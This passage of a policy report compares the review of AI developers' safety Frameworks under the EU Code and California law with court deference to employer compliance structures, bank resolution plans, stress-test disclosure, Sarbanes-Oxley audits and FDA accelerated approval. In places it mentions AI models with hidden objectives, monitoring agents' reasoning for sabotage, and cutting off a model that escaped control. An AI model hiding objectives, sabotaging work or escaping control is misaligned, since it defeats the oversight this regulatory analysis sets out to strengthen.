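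Using the same data, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) showed in *When organizations rule* that deference became more common as the structures spread. It appeared in 20 to 30 percent of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In appeal court opinions, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

Employers also won more often when judges deferred to their structures. Krieger and colleagues estimate that each structure a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds. For an employee with the sample's average chance of 43 percent, one such structure would lower that chance to about 20 percent. A structure that a judge had examined and found adequate helped the employer only slightly more than one the judge deferred to.

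These are correlations, and a judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and cite the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this fully explains the link. The link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also persisted in 450 opinions on employers' requests to win without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. The researchers add that employers learn from the published opinions that ineffective policies will protect them, even if the judge cited the policy only after deciding.

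Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred more often in cases about an employer's intent than in harassment cases, even though Supreme Court rulings had made company policies relevant to harassment. Intent is hard to observe, so judges seem to have looked for visible signs of good management instead. A hidden objective in an AI model is also hard to observe, and an official who can't test for one may settle for evidence that the company has a committee on the subject.

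The EU Code already lets regulators infer compliance with one duty from a company's structure. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the duty to define responsibilities is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a company has filled certain roles, as appropriate to the risks. These include a board committee or independent body for oversight, and a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. This is reasonable for a duty about who is responsible, but it would become a problem if the AI Office took the organisation chart as evidence that the risks were under control. Krieger and colleagues cite studies of employers that created compliance offices and gave them no real authority.

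American discrimination law did not require employers to have these structures, so a judge had some reason to read them as a sign of goodwill. The AI laws do require a Framework, so having one shows only that the company has done the minimum.

The remedy is to examine whether the structure works. In a 1986 case, an employer said that its policy against hiring relatives prevented a woman's promotion. The court ruled for her, finding that the employer had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there and had not mentioned it to her until she complained. An official can test a developer's Framework in the same way, for example by asking when it last delayed a release. The EU Code requires a company's yearly assessment of its Framework to include any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them, so the AI Office can start there. Some structures do work. Krieger and colleagues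 cite research in which hiring and promotion goals with timetables, for which employers were accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little.

### The loops in the AI laws

Courts gradually read employers' practice into the discrimination statutes. In the AI laws, the drafters wrote industry practice into the text from the beginning.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics for a Framework, the first of which is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The section does not specify how many companies make a consensus. Few detailed standards existed when the first companies wrote their Frameworks, so the published Frameworks are the most obvious evidence of what the industry agrees on. For transparency reports, developers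 are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices.

When the law was signed, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described it as requiring companies to publish how they have "incorporated" these standards and practices. The statute requires less. A company must describe how it "approaches" incorporating them, and could perhaps answer that it incorporates very few. Common practice therefore only loosely constrains later filings in California. It could still matter in court, because the law excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", and a judge might look at other developers to decide what was reasonable.

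The EU Code is more demanding. Signatories commit to "adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" and to updating it so that it remains "at least state-of-the-art". The strength of this promise depends on three definitions in the glossary:

| Term in the EU Code | Definition | What could raise the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | What is "accepted amongst providers" as best at assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time | A change in what the companies accept |
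| State of the art | The leading edge of research, governance and technology, ahead of "best practice" | New research, even if no company uses it yet |
| Appropriate | "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer | A stricter reading of what is suitable |

The definition of "best practice" is circular, since the companies whose filings are under review decide together what counts as best. "State of the art" avoids this problem, because an academic who publishes a better test can raise the standard without any company's agreement. But many of the Code's detailed duties require only what is "appropriate", and best practice can satisfy that. For example, a signatory must develop "appropriate" risk scenarios and carry out an "appropriate" assessment of its Framework. According to a recital, appropriate measures "will often require"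 at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Because "often" doesn't specify which cases require it, a company and the AI Office could have a long dispute over whether a particular case does.

Readers disagree about how high a standard the Code sets. The European Commission says the safety chapter describes state-of-the-art practices, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "a minimum standard of practice". If both are right, the minimum standard is state-of-the-art practice, which is hard to reconcile with a median score of 18 percent for the Frameworks that SaferAI graded.

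Under an appendix to the Code, a weak first report can also become the baseline for later models, much as an older medical device can for a new one in the United States. A company may treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if the model went on sale before the Code was published. It may also do so if it has completed the model's risk assessment and judged the risk acceptable, and the AI Office "has received its Model Report", which the Office does not have to approve. A later model that is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk is then exempt from some duties, including updating its Model Report every six months. The company must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model also must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, so the exemption should not help a company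 whose next model is much more capable.

The AI Office can weaken these loops without rewriting the Code. A recital says the chapter should be interpreted in accordance with the Office's guidance, so the Office could issue guidance on when common practice is not good enough. Signatories must also keep a justification for each best practice or state-of-the-art method they rely on, and the Office can ask for it. A justification that cites only other companies' Frameworks would be a warning sign.

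### Published templates

A template makes copying easier, though the copied text may be better than what companies would have written themselves. The best-known template is *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It is in the public domain, so any developer can paste it into its own document. The November 2025 version has a key showing which text derives from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither, such as best practices.

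METR's August version would improve many of the Frameworks that SaferAI graded. Companies tended to answer the risk of losing control of a model with open research, whereas METR's version lists safeguards, such as limiting an AI agent's permissions, monitoring its written reasoning for signs of sabotage and requiring human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It also proposes a measurable threshold for dangerous cyberattack capability, which a model reaches when it can solve half of the challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

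For the biological and chemical tier, METR instead presumes that a model has reached the threshold if its benchmark scores are similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had decided, as a precaution, that they might have reached a similar threshold. Early company practice therefore directly defines the test, but in a cautious direction, because the three companies had added safeguards. METR also allows later evidence to overturn the presumption.

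METR warns readers not to treat the template as a standard. In August it wrote that the template did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, that the Code did not prescribe the template's tiers and that the safeguards might not be sufficient. By November it was blunter, writing "We do not believe it is state-of-the-art". But a company can delete the warning when it copies the template. If several companies adopt the eight-hour line, an official may come to see it as the industry's considered view, although none of them has justified it.

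The template is least likely to narrow practice where METR left gaps. It has a placeholder for companies to explain why they test at particular points in development, and in August it let developers define the tier for harmful manipulation. A regulator that publishes its own template could leave such gaps on purpose, fixing the headings and units but leaving the thresholds and their justification blank. It could then look for nearly identical answers in those blanks to see where companies had copied rather than worked out their own.

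### A pass mark at the median

Suppose five companies submit filings and a regulator scores them 80, 70, 50, 40 and 30. The regulator doesn't want to demand more than the industry can manage, so it sets the pass mark at the median, 50. The effect of this pass mark depends on what the two best companies do next.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filings | 80 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 54 |
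| Every company does only what passes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the weak companies change | 80 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

If every company does only what passes, the two weakest gain 30 points between them and the two strongest lose 50. The average falls to 50, and the regulator no longer has an example of better practice to point to. If the strong companies stay where they are, the average rises to 60. If they give up 60 percent of their lead over the pass mark, the average doesn't change. The median of the second round is still 50 in all these cases, so a regulator that repeats the rule never raises the standard.

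Companies with strong practices have reasons to weaken them, since good practice costs money and specific promises create legal risk under SB 53. Some companies had already weakened their commitments before that law took effect. Others may hold back from the start if they expect good practice to become compulsory. But customers and employees may care about safety, and a company that weakens its Framework must now explain why in California and the EU. Nobody yet knows whether the pressure to weaken practices is stronger than the pressure to maintain them, so a regulator should track the best filings separately from the average.

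The average can also mislead because it counts every company equally. If a disaster could come from any of the five, raising the weakest from 30 to 50 may matter more than the points the strongest lose. But if the best filers also build the most capable models, as OpenAI and Anthropic roughly do, their decline could matter more than the others' improvement.

### When convergence helps

Some convergence between companies is useful. Companies are hard to compare when they define their risk tiers differently, and common headings, units and descriptions of test conditions would make it easier for officials and researchers to compare them. Little useful variety would be lost, because the choice of heading doesn't make a model safer. Convergence also helps with practices that other industries have already tested, such as internal audit, because a company that does nothing would improve by copying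 a competitor. A company with almost no plan would also benefit from adopting a mediocre one.

Convergence is more dangerous in areas where nobody has a good method yet, such as detecting hidden objectives. Suppose five companies' models share a flaw, and each company uses a test that has a 50 percent chance of catching it. If the tests miss the flaw independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 percent. If all five companies use the same test and it gives the same result for every model, the chance is 50 percent. Real tests would miss some of the same flaws, so variety would help less than this example suggests, but a regulator that makes everyone use one test loses that benefit entirely.

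A method can also become outdated while developers are still adopting it. METR's August 2025 template included one worked-out tier for cyberattacks, which covered models that could carry out damaging attacks on their own. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released Astra, which it rated capable of such attacks. A developer that had copied METR's tier and had a model similar to Astra would need to add a higher tier to satisfy the EU Code.

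## How did bank regulators treat the first wind-down plans?

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, it had made no preparations for failing, and its collapse disrupted much of the financial system. The US government's alternative to such a bankruptcy was to rescue a bank with public money. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, also called living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in good order without a rescue. Two agencies review the plans: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks.

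The agencies began in a position like the AI Office's. They had to judge a kind of document that hardly anyone had written before, and the companies writing it knew their own business far better than any official did. The agencies have since reviewed eight rounds of plans from the largest banks, and their letters and announcements show how their demands changed.

### The first two rounds

Before the banks filed their first plans, the two agencies told them there was "no expectation" that the agencies would find those plans deficient. The agencies wrote this with their rule of November 2011, and said the initial plans would be a foundation for stronger ones "over the next few years" (quoted in Federal Reserve, 2014). This was close to provisional acceptance, although the agencies set no date for the leniency to end.

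Eleven large banks, four of them foreign, filed their first wind-down plans in July 2012, and smaller ones followed later. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*, agency staff had already identified each bank's critical operations.

The agencies found significant gaps in these plans and in April 2013 issued guidance naming five obstacles every bank had to address. Insolvency proceedings for different parts of the bank might conflict, and foreign authorities might not cooperate. Some parts of the bank relied on others for essential services. Trading partners might cancel their contracts, and the bank might run out of cash. The agencies also changed some of the assumptions banks had to use, and moved the next deadline from July to October 2013 to give banks time.

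The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) acknowledged that the second plans had better narratives and tried to address the obstacles. But in August 2014 the agencies sent all eleven banks letters about serious shortcomings, many of which the banks shared. The banks assumed, without good support, that customers, investors and regulators would act in ways that suited the plans during a crisis. They had also failed to make, or in some cases even identify, the changes to their structure that an orderly bankruptcy would need. The 2013 guidance had mostly led the banks to describe themselves better, which was easier than reorganising.

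The agencies could recognise these shared mistakes because they judged each plan by the legal test of whether it would work in bankruptcy, not just against the other plans.

The FDIC and the Fed disagreed about how severely to judge the plans. The FDIC's board found all eleven "not credible", while the Fed said only that the banks must take immediate action. A finding has legal consequences only if both agencies make it, so the FDIC's had no direct legal effect. Both agencies warned that they expected to use their power to reject plans if the 2015 versions did not respond to the agencies' letters. They also wanted each bank to have a simpler legal structure and a holding company that would make it easier to wind up. Each bank was to change its financial contracts so that partners could not end them immediately, keep shared services running, and be able to produce reliable information quickly.

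The letters arrived about ten months after the banks had filed. According to the Federal Reserve, the banks had already submitted their 2014 plans by then, so they had written those plans without that feedback on the previous round.

### The rejections of 2016

For the 2015 plans, the Fed and the FDIC each set up some teams to review individual banks and others that each compared all the banks on a single issue (a horizontal review). In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, only the Fed rejected Morgan Stanley's, and neither rejected Citigroup's.

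The agencies divided weaknesses into two grades. A "deficiency" could undermine the feasibility of the plan, and a bank that didn't fix it risked tighter rules. A "shortcoming" only raised questions about feasibility and could wait until the next full plan, but it might become a deficiency if the bank hadn't fixed it by then. The agencies also treated a lack of demonstrable progress since the 2014 letters as a possible deficiency in itself, so a bank could fail with a plan no worse than its previous one.

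Most of the deficiencies concerned what the banks could do in practice. JPMorgan, for example, had inadequate models for estimating how much cash its main subsidiaries would need in a crisis, and its options for selling businesses were not specific enough. Bank of New York Mellon had made too little progress in identifying the services its subsidiaries shared.

In 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC published their decisions on the plans together with their letter to each bank, an explanation of how they had assessed the plans, and new guidance for 2017 (*Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*). Banks could see what their competitors had done wrong, and outsiders could check whether the agencies had treated similar weaknesses alike.

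By then the process had also helped change the banks. All eight had signed an industry protocol that temporarily stops trading partners from ending derivatives contracts when a bank fails. Many had rewritten contracts with important suppliers so that services would continue if the bank went bankrupt.

The five banks had until 1 October 2016 to fix their deficiencies. Four of them did, but Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three. The Federal Reserve and FDIC then banned it from setting up international banking entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary, according to their *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). They said they would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016 level if its revised plan in March 2017 fell short, and could make it sell businesses if it had not fixed the deficiencies within two years. Wells Fargo's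 March plan was good enough, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April, according to their *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

### From plans to proof

The agencies have not jointly found a deficiency at any of the eight banks since, but they kept finding new things to ask for.

| Plans filed | Result | Main demands for the next plans |
|---|---|---|
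| 2012 | Significant gaps, no rejections | Address five obstacles |
| 2013 | FDIC alone rejects all 11 plans | Change structures, contracts and shared services |
| 2015 | Both agencies reject 5 of 8 | Fix deficiencies, follow new guidance |
| 2017 | Shortcomings at 4 of 8 | More work on cash, loss absorption, derivatives and payments |
| 2019 | Shortcomings at 6 of 8 | Produce reliable data under stress |
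| 2021 | Shortcoming at Citigroup | Improve data quality and management |
| 2023 | Shortcomings at 4 of 8 | Fix derivatives weaknesses, plan for contingencies |
| 2025 | No shortcomings | Few new instructions |

After the 2017 round, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017) credited banks with changing their structures so that investors could bear losses in an orderly way. The agencies also considered a two-year cycle because they and the banks needed more time. For the 2019 round, regreport.info's *Fed, FDIC announce 2019 'living will' results* (2019) reported that six banks could not show that they would "reliably" produce the data needed to carry out their plans in a crisis.

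The agencies split again over Citigroup's 2023 plan. The FDIC considered a weakness in the plan a deficiency, but the Fed did not. Under their rule, the milder finding counts when they disagree, so the weakness was only a shortcoming, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). Citigroup also had an unresolved data shortcoming from 2021.

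The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (May 2026) reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans of the eight banks or of 56 foreign banks. The agencies published letters for 15 more organisations in September. The largest banks file again in 2027.

The number of rejections fell from five to none, but this does not measure how much the plans improved, because the agencies changed what they were testing. Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, abstained from the FDIC board's vote on the 2026 letters. Explaining why, Gould (2026) complained that the process had grown from planning to "planning plus capabilities", and then to assurance that the capabilities work. A bank that passed in 2017 might have failed by the standard of 2023. The agencies may also have become more lenient. Moore & Van Allen's *A lighter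 supervisory touch but not a lower bar* notes that the 2026 letters kept the focus on capabilities but let the banks decide how to refine them.

Gould's wider criticism in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) concerns fairness. He says the agencies issued guidance in April 2016 for the 2017 plans without first asking for public comment. The guidance was not formally binding, but in it the agencies told the banks to "satisfactorily address" its contents. The agencies had just rejected five plans, so the banks followed the guidance. The agencies asked for comments on largely the same text in 2018 and finalised it in 2019, by which time the banks had already built it into their operations. The guidance also introduced new measures of the capital and cash that a bank would need in bankruptcy. Gould has checked such models for banks and considers them speculative, but he understands that they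 now constrain how banks run their business.

This is lock-in by the regulator instead of by the industry. Gould goes further and argues that the agencies failed the 2015 plans for not meeting expectations that had never been made public. That seems overstated. In August 2014 the agencies publicly asked for simpler legal structures and continuity of shared services, and they cited both among the deficiencies in 2016. His complaint is stronger for the detailed measures of capital and cash, which the agencies spelled out only in later guidance and letters. He used to draft resolution plans for banks and others, so he knows the burden first-hand, though mostly from the filers' side.

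### Silicon Valley Bank's first plan

None of the eight largest US banks has failed since they began filing, so nobody knows whether their plans would work. Smaller banks provide some evidence. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had $209 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023 after a run by its depositors. It had filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC on 1 December 2022, under a rule that has large insured banks explain how the agency could wind them up. That rule is separate from section 165(d), which covers plans for a holding company's bankruptcy.

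Silicon Valley Bank's plan was poor. FDIC officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that it did not list potential buyers for the bank or parts of it. It also did not set out how much cash the bank would need in a crisis, or how the bank would communicate with the public. The FDIC was still reviewing the plan when the bank failed, so the bank had received no feedback.

The FDIC's own decisions had contributed to this. In November 2018 it suspended the filing requirement while it considered a new rule. It resumed the requirement for the largest banks in 2021, with the first plans due at the end of 2022. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) found that without the pause, SVB would probably have filed in 2019. Instead, 21 banks filed on the same day, and the division that received their plans was short of staff and had never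 reviewed such plans before. It had asked for 16 more permanent positions in the responsible branch and received approval for 11.

The FDIC division that handles failed banks also got access to SVB's plan only on 9 March, the day before the bank closed, so it knew little in advance about the bank's staff, technology or intended wind-down strategy. The FDIC's typical timeline for a large failure allowed about 90 days of final preparation, but the agency learned only one day ahead that SVB might fail.

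First Republic Bank seems a useful comparison with SVB. It was slightly larger, and its December 2022 plan was its third. When it failed on 1 May 2023, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan the same day. SVB took 16 days to sell, and the government had to invoke an emergency exception to protect all its depositors. FDIC officials told the inspector general that SVB's plan was less mature because it had not been through several rounds of review, and that this made the bank harder to wind up. But depositors had begun leaving First Republic in large numbers seven weeks before it failed, so the FDIC had far more warning. That warning may explain the difference in outcome better than the two extra rounds of planning do. First Republic's failure was still expensive despite its better plan, since Gould points to substantial losses for the deposit insurance fund in both cases.

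A good plan would not have saved SVB either, because resolution plans apply after a bank has failed. SVB failed because of how it managed its risks and how officials supervised it. GAO found that supervisors had identified weaknesses at SVB but had not escalated their actions enough. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also found that the Fed's approach had not evolved with the bank's risks. An official who reads only the filing could miss the problem that causes the company to fail.

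In July 2024, after the 2023 bank failures, the FDIC tightened its rule and added regular tests of whether a bank could do what its plan described. The new rule also pushed banks to plan around a "bridge bank", a temporary bank that the FDIC runs after a failure while it looks for a buyer. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, argued that this went against a key lesson of those failures, when bridge banks lost customers and value. He thinks the FDIC should generally aim to sell a failed bank over a weekend. If he is right, a bank that fully complied with the new rule would have prepared for the worse outcome.

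In April 2025, under Hill, the FDIC dropped the requirement to plan around a bridge bank and stopped judging whether plans were credible, a standard he called "highly subjective". It kept the requirement that a bank be able to set up an online data room quickly, so that buyers could inspect its books. Hill says, for example, that a list of key employees in a plan is less valuable than the ability to produce an accurate one on the day of failure.

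A June 2026 proposal would make these changes permanent and remove more than half of the required content, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). KPMG says it would also remove the public section. Outsiders would then have much less chance of noticing the next mistake in the FDIC's requirements.

### Publishing the stress-test models

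The Fed also has to decide how much to reveal about its own methods. In its annual stress tests, it uses models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. For years the Fed described these models in general terms but did not publish them in full. Banks objected that they could not predict their capital requirements or challenge errors in the models, and their trade associations sued in December 2024.

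On 24 October 2025 the Fed approved a proposal for more transparency, along with the recession scenarios for the 2026 test. Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (October 2025)* (2025) records a vote of 6 to 1, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting. Disclosure has clear advantages, because a company should be able to know the standard it must meet and outside experts may find mistakes the regulator's staff missed.

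Banks that know the Fed's model could arrange their business around it. Suppose a type of loan would lose 8 percent of its value in a real crisis, but the model predicts 4 percent. For another type, both figures are 6 percent. A bank that knows this can move $100 billion from the second type to the first. It then needs $2 billion less capital, although its losses in a crisis would be $2 billion larger. If every bank does the same, an error in the model weakens the whole banking system. When the Fed expanded its disclosures in 2019, it still withheld the full models, partly because banks might adopt similar ones and miss the same risks.

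Something similar had already happened to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market. Their regulator published its stress-test model in a rule in 2001. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and that the model's house-price scenario was too mild. The companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. Much of the harm came from the regulator's failure to update the model, so the case is not simply an argument for secrecy. But a model written into a published rule is harder to change than one that officials can revise each year.

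Keeping a regulator's model secret doesn't fully prevent banks from copying it, because they can learn a good deal about it by comparing its results over several years. A regulator can reduce this risk by publishing its models but varying the scenarios, or by using a second method that companies have not seen. The problem is worse for AI tests, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model on them.

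### When the first practice is too costly

A first round can also set a standard that is too demanding. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. An outside auditor must also report on the controls at larger companies.

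The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, wrote detailed instructions in Auditing Standard No. 2, and the first large companies had to comply for financial years ending from November 2004. Auditors tested a great many controls, including many whose failure was very unlikely to cause a serious error in the accounts. They had good reason to be cautious, since an inspector or a court might blame them for testing too little, and the client paid for any extra tests.

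The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had estimated that managers' assessments would cost a company an average of about $91,000 a year, excluding auditors' fees. In a survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, the average total for the first year was $4.36 million. The figures are not directly comparable because the survey included auditors' fees and covered mainly larger companies, but those differences seem too small to explain the whole gap.

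In May 2005 the Board issued guidance urging auditors to use more judgement and concentrate on the greatest risks. Costs fell, but companies still complained of excessive testing, and in 2007 the Board replaced the standard. The new one, Auditing Standard No. 5, required auditors to start with the risks of a material error in the accounts and work down to the controls that addressed those risks. It dropped the requirement to evaluate management's assessment process and let auditors rely more on work that others had done.

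A 2009 SEC study found that the average cost for companies subject to both parts of section 404 fell 19 percent, from $2.87 million before the 2007 reforms to $2.33 million afterwards. The new standard probably explains only part of the drop. In the association's surveys, the average had already fallen by about a third between the first year and 2006, while the old standard still applied, as companies finished their one-off work and learned what auditors wanted.

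The first auditors of AI developers in Illinois may face the same incentives in 2028. If they fear blame for missing something, they may check every minor procedure in a Framework, and the developer's staff may spend their time documenting procedures instead of testing models.

### What carries over to AI filings

The bank agencies' early leniency did not commit them to accepting weak plans later, because they had said from the start that they expected more. They gave banks a list of shared weaknesses before rejecting any plans, and then counted a lack of progress against them. An AI regulator could do the same with the Frameworks it already has. It could also follow the agencies in moving from reviewing documents to asking for demonstrations. If a developer's Framework described how it would cut off a model that escaped its control, an official could ask to see the company do it in an exercise.

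The banks took the letters seriously because the two agencies could reject a plan, restrict a bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. California cannot reject a Framework, however weak. The AI Office has stronger powers but has never used them on a Framework, so companies cannot yet tell what would happen if they ignored a critical letter from it.

Bank supervisors also know much more about the companies they oversee than the AI Office does. Their examiners work on the largest banks all year and can compare a plan with the bank's own records. The AI Office mostly has to ask for documents or arrange an evaluation. Even bank examiners did not act in time at SVB, so a regulator that sees less should be slower to be reassured by a good filing.

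The stress tests rely on decades of data about how loans perform in recessions, and the FDIC has been winding up failed banks since 1933. AI regulators have a few recent incidents and no record of the catastrophes that the filings are meant to prevent. They are therefore more likely than bank regulators to ask for the wrong thing, as the FDIC may have done with bridge banks, and have more reason to keep their requirements easy to change.

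AI regulators also have less time to give feedback than bank regulators did. A ten-month review was slow even for banks that filed once a year. Under the EU Code, a developer must generally update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, so feedback that took ten months would usually concern a report the company had already replaced.

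## What happened when drug and device regulators accepted early evidence?

Unlike bank regulators, who asked for better wind-down plans in each round while the banks kept operating, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a drug or medical device can be sold at all, often before there is strong evidence that it works. Two of its routes to market handle early evidence in opposite ways. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug on incomplete evidence but must run a trial to confirm the benefit. Under the 510(k) route, a company mostly has to show that its device resembles one already on sale, and the new device can then serve as the comparison for the next.

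### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious diseases. Normally a company has to show that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better, which can take years. Under accelerated approval, it can rely on a "surrogate endpoint", a sign that doctors can measure sooner, such as a shrinking tumour. The FDA must judge the drug's effect on that endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval into a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the agency can withdraw the approval through an expedited procedure. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) describes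 the current rules.

Surrogate measures such as tumour shrinkage can mislead, because the tumour may grow back or the drug's side effects may cancel out the gain. In June 2020 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial did not show longer survival, and the agency withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The accelerated route worked as intended, but the approval stood for six years before it was withdrawn.

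### How often companies confirmed the benefit

In 2018 FDA officials reviewed 25 years of accelerated approvals for cancer treatments and found that 55 percent had gone on to demonstrate a clinical benefit (Brennan 2019, *Makena Withdrawal*). The cancer researcher Bishal Gyawali and colleagues examined what the agency had counted as a benefit for 93 indications (approved uses of a drug for a particular disease) from 1992 to May 2017. According to a summary on Maestro Database (2019), confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of them. For 20 others, the trials showed an improvement in a different surrogate measure, and for another 19, in the same surrogate measure as before approval.

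Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, so that every company had at least five years to finish its trials. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit, yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, according to counts in Oncology Nursing News, so at least nine became permanent without showing the benefit that the trials were meant to confirm. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22 percent of the approvals had ended in withdrawal and that 15 percent still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA did become faster at removing drugs that failed, with the time to withdrawal falling from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period.

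Longer survival is hard to demonstrate because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which can hide a real difference. A drug may also improve people's lives without lengthening them. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials, of which 34 showed a significant effect on survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, which might have justified a drug that didn't extend survival, and 14 of those found a significant effect.

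The same study found that drugs with a survival benefit moved to full approval in a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. A large benefit shows up sooner in a trial, and a company that expects poor results has little reason to hurry. As a result, patients can spend longest on provisionally approved drugs that don't help them.

Many confirmatory trials are also late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete trials, partly because many were recent. But 35 of the 104 had missed an original completion date, four of them by five to almost twelve years. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials from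 2018 to 2021. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late.

The FDA also orders follow-up studies outside accelerated approval, and these fall behind schedule too. When it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, it required a 300-patient safety study of liver damage and other risks. Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the company had enrolled 21 patients by autumn 2025. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug.

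### The case for early access

Patients with a fatal disease may die before a confirmatory trial ends. To estimate the benefit of early access, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 cancer indications with accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare received the drugs before the FDA converted or withdrew the approvals, or before the end of 2020. Applying clinical trial results to these patients, they estimated that early access had added 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022.

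Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain, and 41 of the 90 indications produced none. About 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts often treat as good value. The estimate includes no gain where survival data were missing, so it may understate the benefit.

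These results support early access for some drugs, but the FDA could not have known in advance which three would matter so much. It had to let many drugs through to get that benefit, and the downside came largely from delays in sorting the effective ones from the rest. Naci and colleagues therefore recommend timely trials that measure survival, followed by regulatory action, and don't call for an end to the route.

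### Makena

Makena was an injection to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the trial that led to its approval, 37 percent of the women who received it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those who received a placebo, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The FDA took fewer early births as a sign that fewer babies would die or fall seriously ill. The confirmatory trial, with 1,708 women in nine countries, found no significant effect on early births or on the babies' health.

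| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2009 | Confirmatory trial begins |
| February 2011 | FDA grants accelerated approval |
| October 2018 | Last patient visit in the trial |
| March 2019 | Company announces that the trial found no significant benefit |
| October 2019 | FDA's advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing |
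| August 2021 | FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | Hearing takes place, and advisers vote 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market |
| April 2023 | FDA withdraws the approval |

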